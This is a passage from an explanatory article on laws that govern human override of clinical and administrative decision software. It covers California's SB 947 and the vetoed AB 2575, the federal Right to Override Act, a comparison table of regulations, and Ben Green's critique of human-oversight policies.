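SB 947 mainly protects people whom software evaluates, but an operator can be one of them. If a hospital's system flags a nurse for overriding more alerts than his colleagues, the hospital can't dismiss him based on the flag alone. It can dismiss him if a supervisor reviews his work and agrees with the flag. Like any other operator, the supervisor would be exposed to automation bias, having seen the flag before opening the nurse's file.

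### The vetoed bill on overrides

AB 2575, Assemblymember Ortega's bill, would have dealt with the threat of punishment more directly. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed the other two. The summary of its final version in CalMatters' legislative database sets out two main rules:

- An employer could not retaliate against a worker who used professional judgment in caring for patients, and a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.
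- A company that developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical system could not escape liability by arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause". This is a legal term for a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm.

According to Holland & Knight, the first rule protected workers whether they relied on the system or declined to. If it had protected only overrides, nurses would have had a reason to reject alerts they believed.

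An earlier version of the bill was broader, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of April 2026. It declared a state policy of not penalising workers for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved, banned hospitals from using technology to replace a worker's judgment, and required hospitals to give staff details of how each tool worked and its limits. The bill's author agreed to drop the policy declaration and the ban, and to trim the disclosure requirement. She also agreed to forbid retaliation only when it was based "solely" on an override or on reliance, and to state that workers still had to meet the ordinary standard of care.

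The California Nurses Association and the state's Labor Federation sponsored the bill, and groups including Health Access California and Oakland Privacy supported it. Hospitals, health plans and technology companies opposed it. So did physicians' groups, including the California Medical Association and the state's radiologists and pathologists, even though the bill would have protected clinicians. Their coalition argued that it would apply to basic medication alerts that had worked well for years, and would create "perverse liability incentives". TechNet and two other groups cited software that screens scans for tumours, which radiologists have welcomed even though it replaces part of their judgment.

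The amendments addressed some of these objections by removing the ban on replacing judgment and several of the disclosure duties, but they did not resolve the objection to the liability rule. A hospital that chose a good system could still have been sued because a nurse ignored clear signs that one alert was wrong. However, the April text let a defendant present other evidence about causation and the fault of others, so a jury could have divided the blame. Under the rule, the nurse's mistake could have reduced the company's share of the blame but not eliminated it.

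According to Holland & Knight, Newsom said he vetoed the bill because the "solely based on" standard was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

The second reason has some merit. If a hospital claims that it dismissed a nurse for withholding antibiotics from a patient with sepsis, somebody has to decide whether withholding them was reasonable, and a labour official is poorly placed to judge that. But the legislature could solve this by requiring the Commissioner to ask the nursing board or an independent clinician. The objection to "solely" is also fair, though not for the reason employers would give. A hospital that wanted to punish overrides could add a complaint about lateness to the file and claim a second motive. Ortega had accepted the word in April as a concession to her critics.

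Nonalgorithmic points out that the veto message did not discuss the liability rule. The Commissioner's expertise has no bearing on that rule, since courts would have applied it with the help of expert witnesses. Existing California law stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, however, a developer can still try to blame the nurse who failed to override its software.

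Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list became law. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the Labor Federation, said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare. Newsom praised the aims of AB 2575 and asked the legislature to return to the subject, but he leaves office in January 2027, so a new bill would go to his successor.

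### The federal Right to Override Act

Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stronger bill on 9 October 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require health employers to let professionals override software "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient. That wording could cover Markey's example of a nurse who has to find a supervisor three floors away, because permission that arrives after the treatment is not timely.

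Under the bill, punishment includes dismissal, demotion, a heavier work schedule, a poor performance review, a lost promotion and a "retaliatory investigation". The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation, and ten times as much for repeat violations.

It also covers professionals who make coverage decisions for health insurers. NaviHealth's care coordinators, or at least the licensed ones, could therefore have used it if managers disciplined them for exceeding the software's predictions.

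Its unusual rule on records would require employers to ban the sharing of "override data", meaning any data on whether staff followed the software, if it identified a professional or a group small enough for its members to be identified. Employers could still review how well the software performed. The ban resembles keeping named records away from managers, as the disputes at hospitals and insurers suggest employers should. But it has exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal cases, including malpractice, so it would help nurses who fear their managers much more than those who fear lawsuits.

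The bill's definitions do not cover sharing. A hospital might therefore refuse to let a quality team phone the nurse about a case, or even to show him his own results, in case that counted as sharing.

A larger weakness is that the bill, unlike AB 2575, bans punishment only for overrides. The bill reduces the danger of unjustified overrides by requiring training on when an override is appropriate and by setting up a committee of staff and managers to review the rules every quarter. It would be simpler to also protect staff who accept a recommendation in good faith.

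The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. It will lapse in January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Which rules make overriding easier

The table shows which rules deal with the effort of an override or the punishment that may follow it.

| Rule | Effort of overriding | Punishment for overriding |
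|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Indirectly, if oversight has to be effective | Not mentioned |
| GDPR, Article 22, and the UK test | Only if the human role becomes a token one | Not mentioned |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Requires enough staff | Banned |
| California privacy rules | Require analysis, but not time for it | Not mentioned |
| AB 1979 | Possibly, through "reasonable steps" | Possibly, through "reasonable steps" |
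| SB 947 | Not covered | Banned if based on software alone |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Not covered | Would have been banned |
| Right to Override Act (bill) | Overrides must be timely | Would be banned |

Article 14 read alone comes closest to requiring only an override button, because a provider can supply one without controlling how a hospital treats the people who use it. The other rules require more, but none clearly forbids a form that staff fill in only when they reject a recommendation. With such a form, overrides can still be timely, operators can keep their authority and nobody need be punished, but under the cost model even a small burden can discourage justified overrides.

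Lawmakers can prohibit making a recommendation harder to reject than to accept. The RealPage settlement bars the company from impeding or discouraging rejections, and Article 25 of the Digital Services Act mentions repeated requests. But the settlement binds only one company, and the article covers only online platforms. A general rule could prohibit deployers from requiring more steps, reasons or approvals to reject a recommendation than to accept it, unless they can show that the difference improves decisions. The exception would let a deployer require a second opinion when wrongly rejecting a recommendation could kill someone.

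### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. The evidence suggested to him that people mostly can't. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, give agencies a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

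A legal requirement for human review can let an agency adopt software that increases errors. In an invented example, a welfare agency's caseworkers make 120 mistakes in every 1,000 claims. The agency is considering software that would make 200, which no minister would approve as a replacement for the caseworkers. It proposes instead that caseworkers review each recommendation, and the plan now satisfies the law. The caseworkers catch 20 of the software's 200 errors and make no new ones, so claimants suffer 180 mistakes instead of 120.

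The reply is that the override itself did no harm in this example, because the same software would have made 200 mistakes without it. Whether the oversight rule protected claimants depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. If it would have kept its old procedure, Green is right, because the rule helped to add 60 mistakes. If it would have let the software decide alone, the rule prevented 20. Both seem plausible, and a government short of money is more likely to do the second.

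Green's claim about human ability also does not hold for every job. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many of the tool's faulty scores, although his argument fits the bail judges much better.

His alternative would still allow overrides, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the system. The welfare agency would have failed at the first stage, because a trial would have shown that its caseworkers caught only one error in ten.

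Existing law covers part of this. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. Describing oversight is easier than producing evidence that it works, and the welfare agency could have written a good description. California's SB 503, which Newsom signed with AB 1979, requires those who deploy clinical systems to monitor their effects for bias, according to Holland & Knight. They must therefore check results for differences between groups of patients, but not whether nurses catch wrong alerts.

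Amending Article 27 to require test results would take only a small change in wording, but it would change a lot for deployers, many of whom have never measured how often their staff catch mistakes. Some would find that their staff catch almost none.
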